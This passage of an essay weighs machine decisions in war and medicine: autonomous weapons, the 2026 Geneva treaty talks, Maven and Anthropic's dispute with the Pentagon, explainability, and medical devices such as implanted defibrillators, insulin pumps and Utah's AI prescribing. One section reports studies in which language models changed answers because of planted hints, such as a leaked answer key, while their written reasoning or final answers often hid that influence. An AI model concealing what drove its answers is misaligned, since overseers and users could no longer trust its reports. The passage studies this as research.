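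But a weapon's mechanism can be predictable even when its victims are not. A mine always explodes at the same pressure, yet the army that lays it has no idea whom it will kill. A learned classifier might be opaque inside and still give a commander a much better idea of who will die. For the victims, predictability about who will die is the important kind. A predictable mechanism helps engineers test a weapon and guess how it will behave somewhere new. Decades of experience with Phalanx therefore provide very little evidence about how often a classifier would mistake a farmer for a soldier.

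### The mine comparison in reverse

The precedent of mines can also count against autonomous weapons. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, although the United States, Russia and China never did. The treaty bans mines that go off when a person touches or approaches them. It does not ban the same explosive if a soldier watches the path and sets it off, nor does it ban most anti-vehicle mines. So the same device can be legal or illegal depending on whether a human decides to fire it, which is close to the rule that opponents of autonomous weapons want.

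The reason for the rule may be different, though. States banned these mines largely because they go on killing civilians indiscriminately for years, and an autonomous weapon need not be indiscriminate or stay active that long. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who object to autonomous weapons because machines cannot act for the right reasons, note that a mine able to discriminate could be better than one that cannot. If an ordinary minefield would kill ten civilians, one that recognised and spared nine civilians in ten would kill about one. This improvement doesn't show that the new mine is better than one that a soldier detonates, or than no mine. And if an army trusted such mines enough to lay ten times as many, about ten civilians would still die.

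Leveringhaus points out that armies struggle to remove mines when the fighting stops, a problem that better sensors would not solve. An autonomous submarine in the open ocean might be just as hard to recall and far more capable of continuing to fight. A weapon that switches itself off after an hour would largely avoid the problem, provided the switch works.

Support for the mine ban has recently weakened. Burkhalter, writing for Swissinfo in September 2026, lists the withdrawal of several countries among the setbacks for humanitarian disarmament. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left, citing the threat from Russia. These governments decided that they needed mines more than they had thought, even though mines were no better than before at distinguishing children from soldiers. Their departure shows that states think military need can outweigh even a strong humanitarian objection,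 which is a reason to doubt that a ban on autonomous weapons would hold in a crisis.

### Where states draw the line

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does not want to ban everything in the table. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes that states prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale of use. In a working paper that August, ICRC (2026) also asked states to confine the permitted weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. This would exclude a house that soldiers are using as a headquarters, because only its use makes it a target, and a machine would have to infer that use from context.

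Phalanx would probably still be allowed under this scheme, and so might the Harpy, with tighter limits on where and how long it flies. In each of the precedents, a human made a judgement that becomes less reliable as time passes and the weapon moves, and the limits address this too. A decision to switch on Phalanx during an attack is minutes old when the gun fires, but a mine may explode 30 years after someone decided to lay it.

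The scheme treats a soldier in a tank differently from the soldier walking beside it, although an enemy may normally attack both. That rule is sensible as long as machines are bad at recognising combatants. If they become good at it, the Red Cross will need to rely on its other objection, that machines should not make life-and-death decisions about people at all. UN secretary general António Guterres and Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric had this objection in mind when they called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

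US policy is looser. A Pentagon directive, last revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human to approve each attack. Senior officials generally have to review a new autonomous weapon before the military develops it and again before it is fielded. The directive exempts supervised systems that target objects to protect ships and bases from sudden attacks. It therefore makes an exception for weapons like the Phalanx without treating them as a precedent for every other type.

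In November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that covers weapons such as blinding lasers, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* reports that an expert group had agreed in September on a definition of these weapons and on the need for meaningful human control. Campaigners complained that the group's text did not go far enough on weapons designed to strike people.

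The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By two o'clock on the last morning, the draft spoke of negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the conference had replaced the first with "elaborate" and dropped the second. An expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, according to the legal news site Jurist, and states will then decide whether it should be binding.

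The main camps were these:

- Three European states (Austria, Belgium and Ireland), three Latin American ones (Brazil, Mexico and Panama) and New Zealand pressed hardest for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count from the middle of the conference, which, as Jurist notes, includes states that were merely open to negotiating one.
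- Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons, and raised procedural objections throughout.
- The United States preferred voluntary norms. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, says it largely favoured leaving each state to impose its own controls.
- China and Iran expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to consider one, while Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Britain preferred a non-binding agreement, according to a second summary of the Guardian's reporting, Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

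The position of France and Germany is unclear. The first summary puts both in a group of 50 states that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate, but the second lists them among those resisting a binding law. They may have changed their position, or they may have wanted negotiations without committing themselves to the result.

Opinions of the outcome also differ. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called it "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the next stage should establish which weapons the law forbids and which it allows under regulation. Løvold thinks that serious states will have to go elsewhere,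 because any party can still block a binding text. His pessimism seems justified, since Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate".

Russia's argument is a legal version of the argument from precedent. Russia is right that the law of war applies to new weapons, so a commander who used an autonomous weapon to attack civilians would already be breaking it. But the same law applied to blinding lasers, and states still chose to ban them specifically in 1995, before they were in wide use. A general duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians sets no specific limit on how long a drone may search alone or how many errors are acceptable.

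### Maven and the pace of decisions

A treaty that required a human to approve every attack would still leave open how much judgment the human exercises. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, for example, the US military used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers find and choose targets. Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

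That is one target every 86 seconds, but the number of strikes alone doesn't show that officers approved them without proper checks. If each target took one officer ten minutes to check, seven officers working around the clock could have checked them all, and planners may have examined many targets before the war. Bot Mutiny, again summarising the Guardian, mentions investigative reports that the US military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. At ten minutes each, that would keep about 167 officers busy at once. With only 20 officers, each decision would get 72 seconds. The officers would remain in the loop, but the speed at which the system produced targets would determine how carefully they could check them.

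One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

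Both accounts could be partly true. Software can work as designed and still present an old record of a building that has since become a school. A human planner with the same record could make the same mistake, so Minab does not show that a person working without Maven would have spared the school. But if officials did ignore warnings, someone had information that might have stopped the strike, and the failure lay in a process that gave people too little time or reason to act on it. The published evidence does not establish how much of the blame belongs to the machine, the data or the people.

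### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Just before the war, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal on weapons in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, were vital, and that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he objected that current AI models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and that the necessary safeguards did not exist, so using them would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to help make the technology more reliable.

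Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the Pentagon had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. He argued instead that a company should not have the authority to dictate how the military makes operational decisions, and that a company's restrictions might endanger troops in the middle of an operation. When Anthropic kept its restrictions, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

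Maven was reportedly running Claude when the war began. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Anthropic's restriction on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented such a use, because officers formally approved the targets.

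The Pentagon has a reasonable point that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how to fight. A missile's maker cannot veto its targets. But the maker designs and tests the missile for that job, while the Pentagon was asking Anthropic to allow a general-purpose model to do a job that Anthropic thought it was unfit for. Parnell's assurance also left the choice with the Pentagon, whose directive permits autonomous weapons after review. Amodei's objection would no longer apply once the models were reliable enough and the safeguards were in place, so it supports waiting but not a permanent ban.

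## Must a machine explain itself when a human expert need not?

Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current models are unreliable. Critics of automated decisions in medicine, courts and lending often demand explanations as well as reliability. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights. Even a network's designers usually cannot tell from its weights why it gave a particular answer. In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords concluded that no AI system should have a substantial impact on someone's life unless it can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions.

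In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that people also fail to meet the standard of explanation demanded of machines. They regard this demand as a double standard, so theirs is an argument from human-machine parity.

### The charge of a double standard

When people explain a decision, they usually cite beliefs and goals. For example, they might say that Mary stayed in on Saturday because she had spent too much that week and is saving for a home. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and contrasts it with explaining how something is designed or what physics it obeys. We don't ask judges to explain their decisions by describing their neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of a machine's decisions should likewise only have to give reasons. A car insurer could tell a customer how much her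 age and experience counted in its algorithm's decision, or that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

They also argue that people often make up their reasons after deciding. People can be prejudiced without knowing it. A review of research on trial publicity found that it sways judges about as much as jurors, although most of them try hard to be impartial. A judge may decide which outcome is fair and only then search for a precedent to support it. Even a judge who states how much weight she gave each factor cannot observe how her brain settled on those weights. People can hold only three or four relationships in short-term memory at a time, while a hard case may involve many more.

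Committee members have to justify their views to one another, but Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem. They cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people waiting for a photocopier were more willing to let a stranger go first if the stranger gave a reason, even one as empty as "because I have to make copies". The experiment is weak support for a claim about serious decisions, because people seem to listen more carefully when more is at stake. When the stranger had five pages to copy, the empty reason raised agreement from 60% to 93%. With 20 pages, agreement was 24% with or without the empty reason, and only a real reason raised it.

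Other defenders of parity cite experiments on "choice blindness". Participants picked which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the other picture and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

This evidence shows that human explanations can be false, but not how often they are false in hospitals or courts. The double standard could also be removed in either direction. Zerilli and colleagues would ask less of machines, but someone alarmed by the evidence could ask more of judges. And a machine that explains itself as well as a person may still make worse decisions. Zerilli and colleagues accept a version of this point, since they want regular performance audits for high-stakes decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them.

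### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have always relied on treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have given lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. These prescriptions are justified by evidence that the drugs help. London concludes that hospitals should judge an opaque system the same way, and calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice".

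London adds that good explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would keep cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which researchers hoped would protect them. They developed more cancer than the control group, and the trial stopped early.

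The comparison with drugs requires evidence from trials, which an accuracy score does not provide. An accuracy score measures how often a system's outputs match the labels in a set of past cases. In a randomised trial, researchers compare the outcomes of patients whose care is guided by the system with those of patients who receive standard care. The trial therefore also tests whether the labels measured the right thing, whether doctors use the output sensibly and whether acting on it makes patients healthier.

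London discusses a neural network that shows how accurate predictions can lead to harmful decisions. It predicted deaths from pneumonia and ranked patients with asthma as lower-risk than other patients. The prediction was correct, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. If 5% of them died with intensive care and 15% without it, a hospital that used the prediction to send 100 asthmatics home would expect 15 deaths instead of 5. A trial would reveal the extra deaths, but the system's score on the old records would stay the same.

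The system's developers chose a less accurate model because they could read it and correct the weight it gave to asthma. This is a good argument for readable models, since reading one can expose a mistake before it kills someone. London replies that the real error was using predictions of how patients fare under existing care to decide who needs care. He is right, but someone still has to notice the error, and a hospital might not know which patterns in its records reflect past treatment.

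Drugs are also an imperfect comparison. A doctor who prescribes lithium cannot explain how it works but can explain why this patient should have it. When a hospital delegates the choice of treatment to a machine, the judgement itself becomes opaque. London answers that a doctor's judgement about an unusual patient already comes from an opaque network in the doctor's head. But unlike an aspirin tablet, which is the same in every hospital, a network trained on one hospital's scanner may do worse with another's. London would therefore test systems on several sets of data, approve them only for particular tasks and keep checking them afterwards.

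Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a similar view by a different argument. Opaque programs are often explained with a second, simpler program that approximates the first and shows which factors seemed to matter, but we then need a reason to believe the second program too. They conclude that trust should rest on reliability, though a reliable diagnosis does not by itself justify a treatment, because someone must still decide what is desirable for the patient. Whether a patient can give informed consent to the use of an opaque system is a separate question.

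*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* raises the practical objection that doctors may prefer systems they can understand to more accurate ones they cannot. Suppose that doctors alone are right 85% of the time, and that they follow an opaque system with 95% accuracy in 60% of cases and a readable one with 93% accuracy in 90% of cases. If whether they follow a system is unrelated to whether it is right, they will be right 91% of the time with the opaque system and about 92% with the readable one. This supports choosing readable systems as advisers but not as deciders, because nobody is there to ignore the machine once the decision has been delegated.

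### When machines may owe more

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard both for faults in a system's design and for systems whose reasons nobody can put into words.

Their example of a design fault is the Boeing 737 Max. In 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 wrongly indicated that the plane's nose was too high. An automatic system that relied on that one sensor kept pushing the nose down, and 189 people died in the crash. An explanation at the level of reasons would be that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to correct it. This explanation is accurate but almost useless, because preventing the next crash requires knowing that the design depended on a single sensor.

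Human behaviour sometimes calls for the same kind of explanation. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, we cite the disorder, not a wish to insult people. But Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that we can often inspect and change an algorithm's design but can rarely do either with a brain, and that this control makes us more responsible for what the algorithm does. They treat the stricter standard for algorithms as a default that other considerations can override, such as the benefits of a powerful system that nobody can explain.

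The argument justifies a demand on manufacturers, but it has less bearing on opaque learned systems, because Boeing's software followed rules its engineers had written. Those rules could be inspected, and the planes crashed anyway, partly because the people who needed to question the design did not know enough about it. Investigators need access to the design, even if patients and passengers do not need it explained to them.

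The other situation involves what Günther and Kasirzadeh call a proper black box. For example, a network might detect dogs in pictures from 1,200 input values, and one of its decisive features might multiply the seventh power of one pixel's value by another value and the cube root of a third, then divide by the cube of a fourth. No ordinary belief, such as "dogs have four legs", corresponds to this feature. We might learn that the network would have reported a dog if one pixel had been blue, but this would not help us predict its answer for the next picture. An approximate explanation might sound sensible, but we could not check that it was faithful to the network. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we can explain only the network's design.

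That conclusion does little to help the person affected. A complete formula for the feature is no more enlightening than the feature itself. People also struggle to say how they recognise a dog, but we trust them because they are nearly always right. The example defeats the claim by Zerilli and colleagues that machines can generally offer the same sorts of reasons as people, but not London's proposal, which never relied on such reasons.

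Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, identifies a benefit of human reasons that holds even if the reasons are false when people give them. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will face criticism if she then hires someone with even less, so she has a motive to apply that reason in future. Follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments support this. Participants who saw the same faces again tended to pick the one they had defended, not the one they had originally chosen. In a similar experiment on political opinions, the altered views lasted at least a week, especially among people who had argued for them.

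A separate program that explains a network's outputs does not make the network act consistently with those explanations. It might report that a prisoner's age led to a prediction of reoffending when the network had used ethnicity, and the network would keep using ethnicity. Peters is right that humans and machines differ in this respect. But the recruiter's new consistency does not help the applicant she rejected for some other, unspoken reason, and it might only make a bad rule permanent.

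### Are human minds uniform and safe?

Both sides so far have compared how much we can see of how each decision-maker works. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people may be just as opaque as machines but argues that their hidden processes are different. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments, so their hidden processes are stable, uniform and safe. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals. Some writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, fear that a powerful AI might carry out an instruction in a disastrous way, for example by turning everything into paper clips. Hill observes that no human decision-maker would do that, however little we know about the human brain.

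The premise is false if "uniform" means that experts reach the same verdicts. Joann Elmore and colleagues reported in 2015 that 115 American pathologists, each reading 60 breast biopsies, agreed with an expert panel 75% of the time overall, but only 48% for atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer. Judges can differ even more. Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found in a 2007 study of American asylum decisions that Colombians in Miami had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and 88% before another in the same building.

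Hill also compares all humans with all AI systems, but a hospital would delegate to one particular system. A fixed image classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, so it is more uniform than 115 pathologists. That is not always an advantage, because when one system decides every case, it can repeat the same mistake across many of them. This is called correlated error, and human disagreement protects against it. If two pathologists each miss 10% of cancers and their mistakes are independent, only 1% will get past both, whereas running the same classifier twice catches nothing new.

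The premise is more plausible as a claim about the kinds of mistakes people make. Pathologists disagree most about borderline cases, where a colleague would expect trouble, so reviewers know where to look for human errors. But a network can fail on an easy image because of a change too small for a person to see, and reviewers may have no idea where to look for such failures.

Hill similarly warns that AI may create new forms of racism and make them harder to detect. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found something close to this in an algorithm that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm used predicted medical costs as a measure of illness. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, it underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to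 46.5%. The researchers discovered the bias by comparing scores with health records, the kind of testing London recommends, and no explanation of a single patient's score would have revealed it.

Hill's claim that humans are "safe" is the weakest of the three, since humans have started every war and carried out every genocide. But we know from long experience roughly how badly a doctor or a judge may behave, and we may not know how badly a new system could behave. Hill accepts that this difference would disappear if AI came in one kind, changed slowly and had been observed for long enough. The stricter standard therefore depends on what we know about a system. A hospital could meet some of Hill's conditions by keeping one version in use instead of replacing it every few months.

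### What language models write about their reasons

Zerilli and their critics had in mind systems that produce a score or a label. Many language models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This changes Peters's argument, because the text can influence the answer that follows. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful if everything in the question that affects the answer does so through the written reasoning. If a hint in the question changes the answer without passing through the text, the reasoning is only a rationalisation.

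In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether 12 openly available models acknowledged in their reasoning that a hint had influenced their answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, then answered them again with hints pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. The hints included an opinion attributed to a Stanford professor and a statement that the model had picked that answer before. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer, then had another model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The reasoning acknowledged it in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases judged, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

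| Hint | Influenced cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data label this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The models disclosed cheating most often and going along with somebody least often, which is a problem for detecting undue deference. The final answers, which are what users see, disclosed less than the reasoning did. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open models, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers.

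These percentages depend heavily on the method. A different grading procedure gave 82.6% overall. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8% while an earlier study found 39%, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Some models may also have switched answers by chance, in which case their explanations correctly left out the hint. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better or worse.

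The comparable human figure could be very low. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none of them mentioned its position, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it mattered. The 69.7% figure is much higher, but the tests are not equally hard, because a shopper would surely remember a professor's recommendation. Young tried a closer equivalent by moving the suggested answer to first place, but this changed too few answers to allow a useful comparison.

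*Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes a test closer to the kind of explanation Zerilli and colleagues recommend. The researchers trained GPT-4o to make choices using particular weights for different attributes, so they knew what drove its decisions, and then asked it to report the weights. The reported and actual weights had a correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match. Squaring 0.54 gives about 0.29, so the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights. A smaller version of the model scored 0.50. GPT-4o's result is much better than guessing, and further training on accurate reports improved it, but such a report should not be the only basis for deciding an appeal.

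How far to trust a model's written reasoning may depend on the kind of model and the difficulty of the task. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length acknowledge the influence of planted cues more often than ordinary models, which rarely do. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's reasoning and finds that whether they affect what follows depends on how hard the task is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, but that a model may also keep writing long after it has settled on one. The reasons a model gives for easy, routine decisions may therefore be the least informative.

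So far, this research supports parity to a limited extent, because neither people nor language models give reliable accounts of their own decisions. It also supports a stricter standard for machines, because their accounts are much easier to check. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factors presented as decisive in a model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as it should. If a model's stated reason for refusing a loan is low income, a bank can raise the income, leave everything else alone and run the application again. It can do this a thousand times, and the earlier runs need not affect the later ones. Nobody can do that with a loan officer, so it is not unfair to require such tests only of machines.

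### Where a track record is possible

If a good record can replace an explanation, delegation should depend partly on whether anyone can build one. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, says in a report on research into trust in algorithms that solid evidence of good decisions would ease concern about how a machine reached them, but that the evidence has to be clear. A defendant or a refused borrower may still be owed reasons for other purposes, such as an appeal.

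A convincing record needs many cases. A system that errs once in 1,000 decisions still has about a 5% chance of making 3,000 without a mistake. A regulator who wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 consecutive correct decisions, or about 30,000 for one in 10,000. A busy radiology department could collect 3,000 scans in weeks, but it might wait years to learn which patients had cancer. A driverless taxi passes through thousands of junctions, and its serious mistakes are usually obvious at once.

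Some decisions prevent us from finding out whether they were mistakes. A court learns whether people it released committed another crime, but not whether those it kept in jail would have done so. Similarly, a lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The lender can find out by approving a small random sample of them and absorbing the losses, but a court that released prisoners at random would risk other people's safety.

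A track record of decisions in war is hard to gather and soon out of date, and there can be no useful record of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Explanations would be most valuable in these cases, but nobody can confirm them against past results.

Testing with altered inputs is a partial substitute, because it can be done without a war. Engineers could show a targeting system thousands of pictures of the same man carrying a rifle, a hoe or nothing, and find out which details make it classify him as a soldier. An army could hardly justify skipping this test by saying that it does not test its soldiers the same way. But passing the test would show only that the system responds to the right details in the pictures its engineers thought to try, and an enemy would look for inputs they had not tried.

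## Which life-and-death medical decisions do machines already make, and what follows?

Doctors have already delegated some decisions that can kill a patient, and unlike armies, they have been able to test the results in trials. An implanted defibrillator shocks a heart without human approval, and an insulin pump changes the dose while its wearer sleeps. Supporters of wider delegation can ask why a machine may do these things but not decide who gets a ventilator. To answer them, we need to know exactly what each device decides, because it often decides less than it seems to.

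### Defibrillators and insulin pumps

Doctors have implanted automatic defibrillators since 1980. The device measures the time between heartbeats. If enough beats come faster than a limit a doctor has set, it charges, checks that the dangerous rhythm is still there and delivers a shock. No human judges the particular episode, so the decision is fully delegated, but it is a single yes-or-no question. A human could rarely answer it in time. In ventricular fibrillation the heart quivers instead of pumping, the patient passes out within seconds, and the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10% with each minute before a shock.

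There is also strong evidence that implanted defibrillators save lives. In 2002, Arthur Moss and colleagues reported a randomised trial of 1,232 people who had survived a heart attack and had a weakened heart. Over an average of 20 months, 14.2% of those with a defibrillator died, compared with 19.8% of those without one. That is about one life saved for every 18 devices.

Much depends on the limit the doctor chooses. In a later trial, Moss and colleagues compared settings in 1,500 patients. Raising the limit from 170 to 200 beats a minute cut the share of patients who received unnecessary shocks or pacing from 20% to 4%, and the share who died from 6.6% to 3.2%. Patients did much worse under the lower limit even though the machine applied both limits as programmed.

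A closed-loop insulin pump makes smaller decisions far more often. A sensor under the skin reports the wearer's glucose level about every five minutes, and a program raises or lowers the flow of insulin in response, up to 288 times a day. A person could make any one of these adjustments, but nobody could keep making all of them. Too much insulin can kill within hours. Most systems still need the wearer to enter their meals, so the wearer delegates only part of the dosing.

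Sue Brown and colleagues tested one such pump in 2019 on 168 people with type 1 diabetes. The control group had a similar sensor and pump but adjusted the doses themselves, so the trial came close to comparing human and machine directly. Over six months, the closed-loop group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% of the day, while the control group's stayed at 59%. One person in the closed-loop group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin.

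### Eye screening without a doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A clinic worker photographs the patient's eyes, and the system either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another screening in 12 months. The decision affects the patient's sight rather than their life, but it is relevant here because the system issues its finding without a doctor checking it.

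In the trial behind the authorisation, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Ordinary clinic staff took the pictures, and the researchers compared the system's results with expert grading of more detailed images. Among the 819 people with complete results, the system detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease (87%) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (90%). It missed 25 people and sent 65 to a specialist unnecessarily.

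Many patients never see an eye specialist, so a machine with those figures, working alone, may still find more disease than referral does. In a 2024 trial by Risa Wolf and colleagues of 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered AI screening at the clinic completed it, but only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor had an exam within six months. If the eye doctor catches 95% of cases, referral with 22% attendance finds about 21 in every 100, while a machine that catches 87% and screens everyone finds 87. H, the moral cost of leaving the decision to humans, therefore has to include the harm to patients whom no human examines.

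Other companies now sell similar systems, but clinics were slow to adopt them. Kevin Wu and colleagues counted about 15,000 US insurance claims for this kind of screening between 2018 and mid-2023, though more than 35 million Americans have diabetes.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI service called Doctronic. The law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but the state can waive such rules for a trial. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the AI to renew a medicine that a licensed provider has already prescribed, but not to start a new one, change the treatment or handle controlled drugs.

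The list has about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma. In each group of medicines, the company's doctors review the first 250 requests before anything goes to a pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). After that, the AI works alone unless its rules require a clinician, and doctors check 5 to 10% of cases each month, as Healthesystems explains. Delegation begins when doctors review requests only after renewal, because the patient may already have the pills by then.

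It is unclear how far Utah has moved towards letting AI renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every renewal. But according to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), updated later that month, a physician does not need to approve each one. State data that journalists obtained in October show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made between January and September. The published figures do not show how many of the completed requests a doctor had approved first.

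In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. That is about 0.6% if physicians reviewed every request, but more than 2% if they reviewed only those the AI completed.

The state's medical licensing board wanted the programme suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every refill. That was a fair answer at the time, but it defends the programme only while the programme delegates no decisions to a machine.

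Two of the state's other arguments rely on human-machine parity. Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is reassuring about the AI's reasoning, but not about whether it has the information it needs. Patients taking the thyroid and heart failure drugs on the list need blood tests, and researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine found no public evidence that the system has access to the results. A reviewer who sees only the information the AI had would miss the same abnormal result.

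The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to patients' existing records, and compares the AI with clinicians, who routinely renew prescriptions, often without full information. The comparison is reasonable for a patient who would otherwise go to an urgent care clinic or run out of pills, but it is much less favourable to the AI for a patient whose own doctor would have noticed that her kidneys were failing.

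Utah has since gone beyond renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a programme that lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne creams. A doctor approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued. For the next 500 patients, a doctor reviews the prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them. After that, a doctor reviews only a weekly sample. Acne creams are a sensible place to learn because they are rarely fatal, but success with them would be weak evidence that an AI can prescribe for heart failure.

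### Who gets the liver

Organ allocation is the hardest precedent, because a liver given to one patient cannot go to another. Before 2018, the UK offered donated livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre ranked its own patients by need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). Since then, a national formula has chosen the patient for many of these livers.

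The formula produces a transplant benefit score. NHSBT, the health service body responsible for organ donation, defines it as the patient's estimated five-year survival with this liver minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to agediscrimination.info. Patients whose blood group and weight suit the liver are then ranked by score, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer.

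Three invented patients show how much depends on the choice of formula. Each figure is how many of the next five years the patient could expect to live.

| Patient | Without a transplant | With this liver | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55, close to death | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Aged 62, very ill | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Aged 30, moderately ill | 2.5 | 4.7 | 2.2 |

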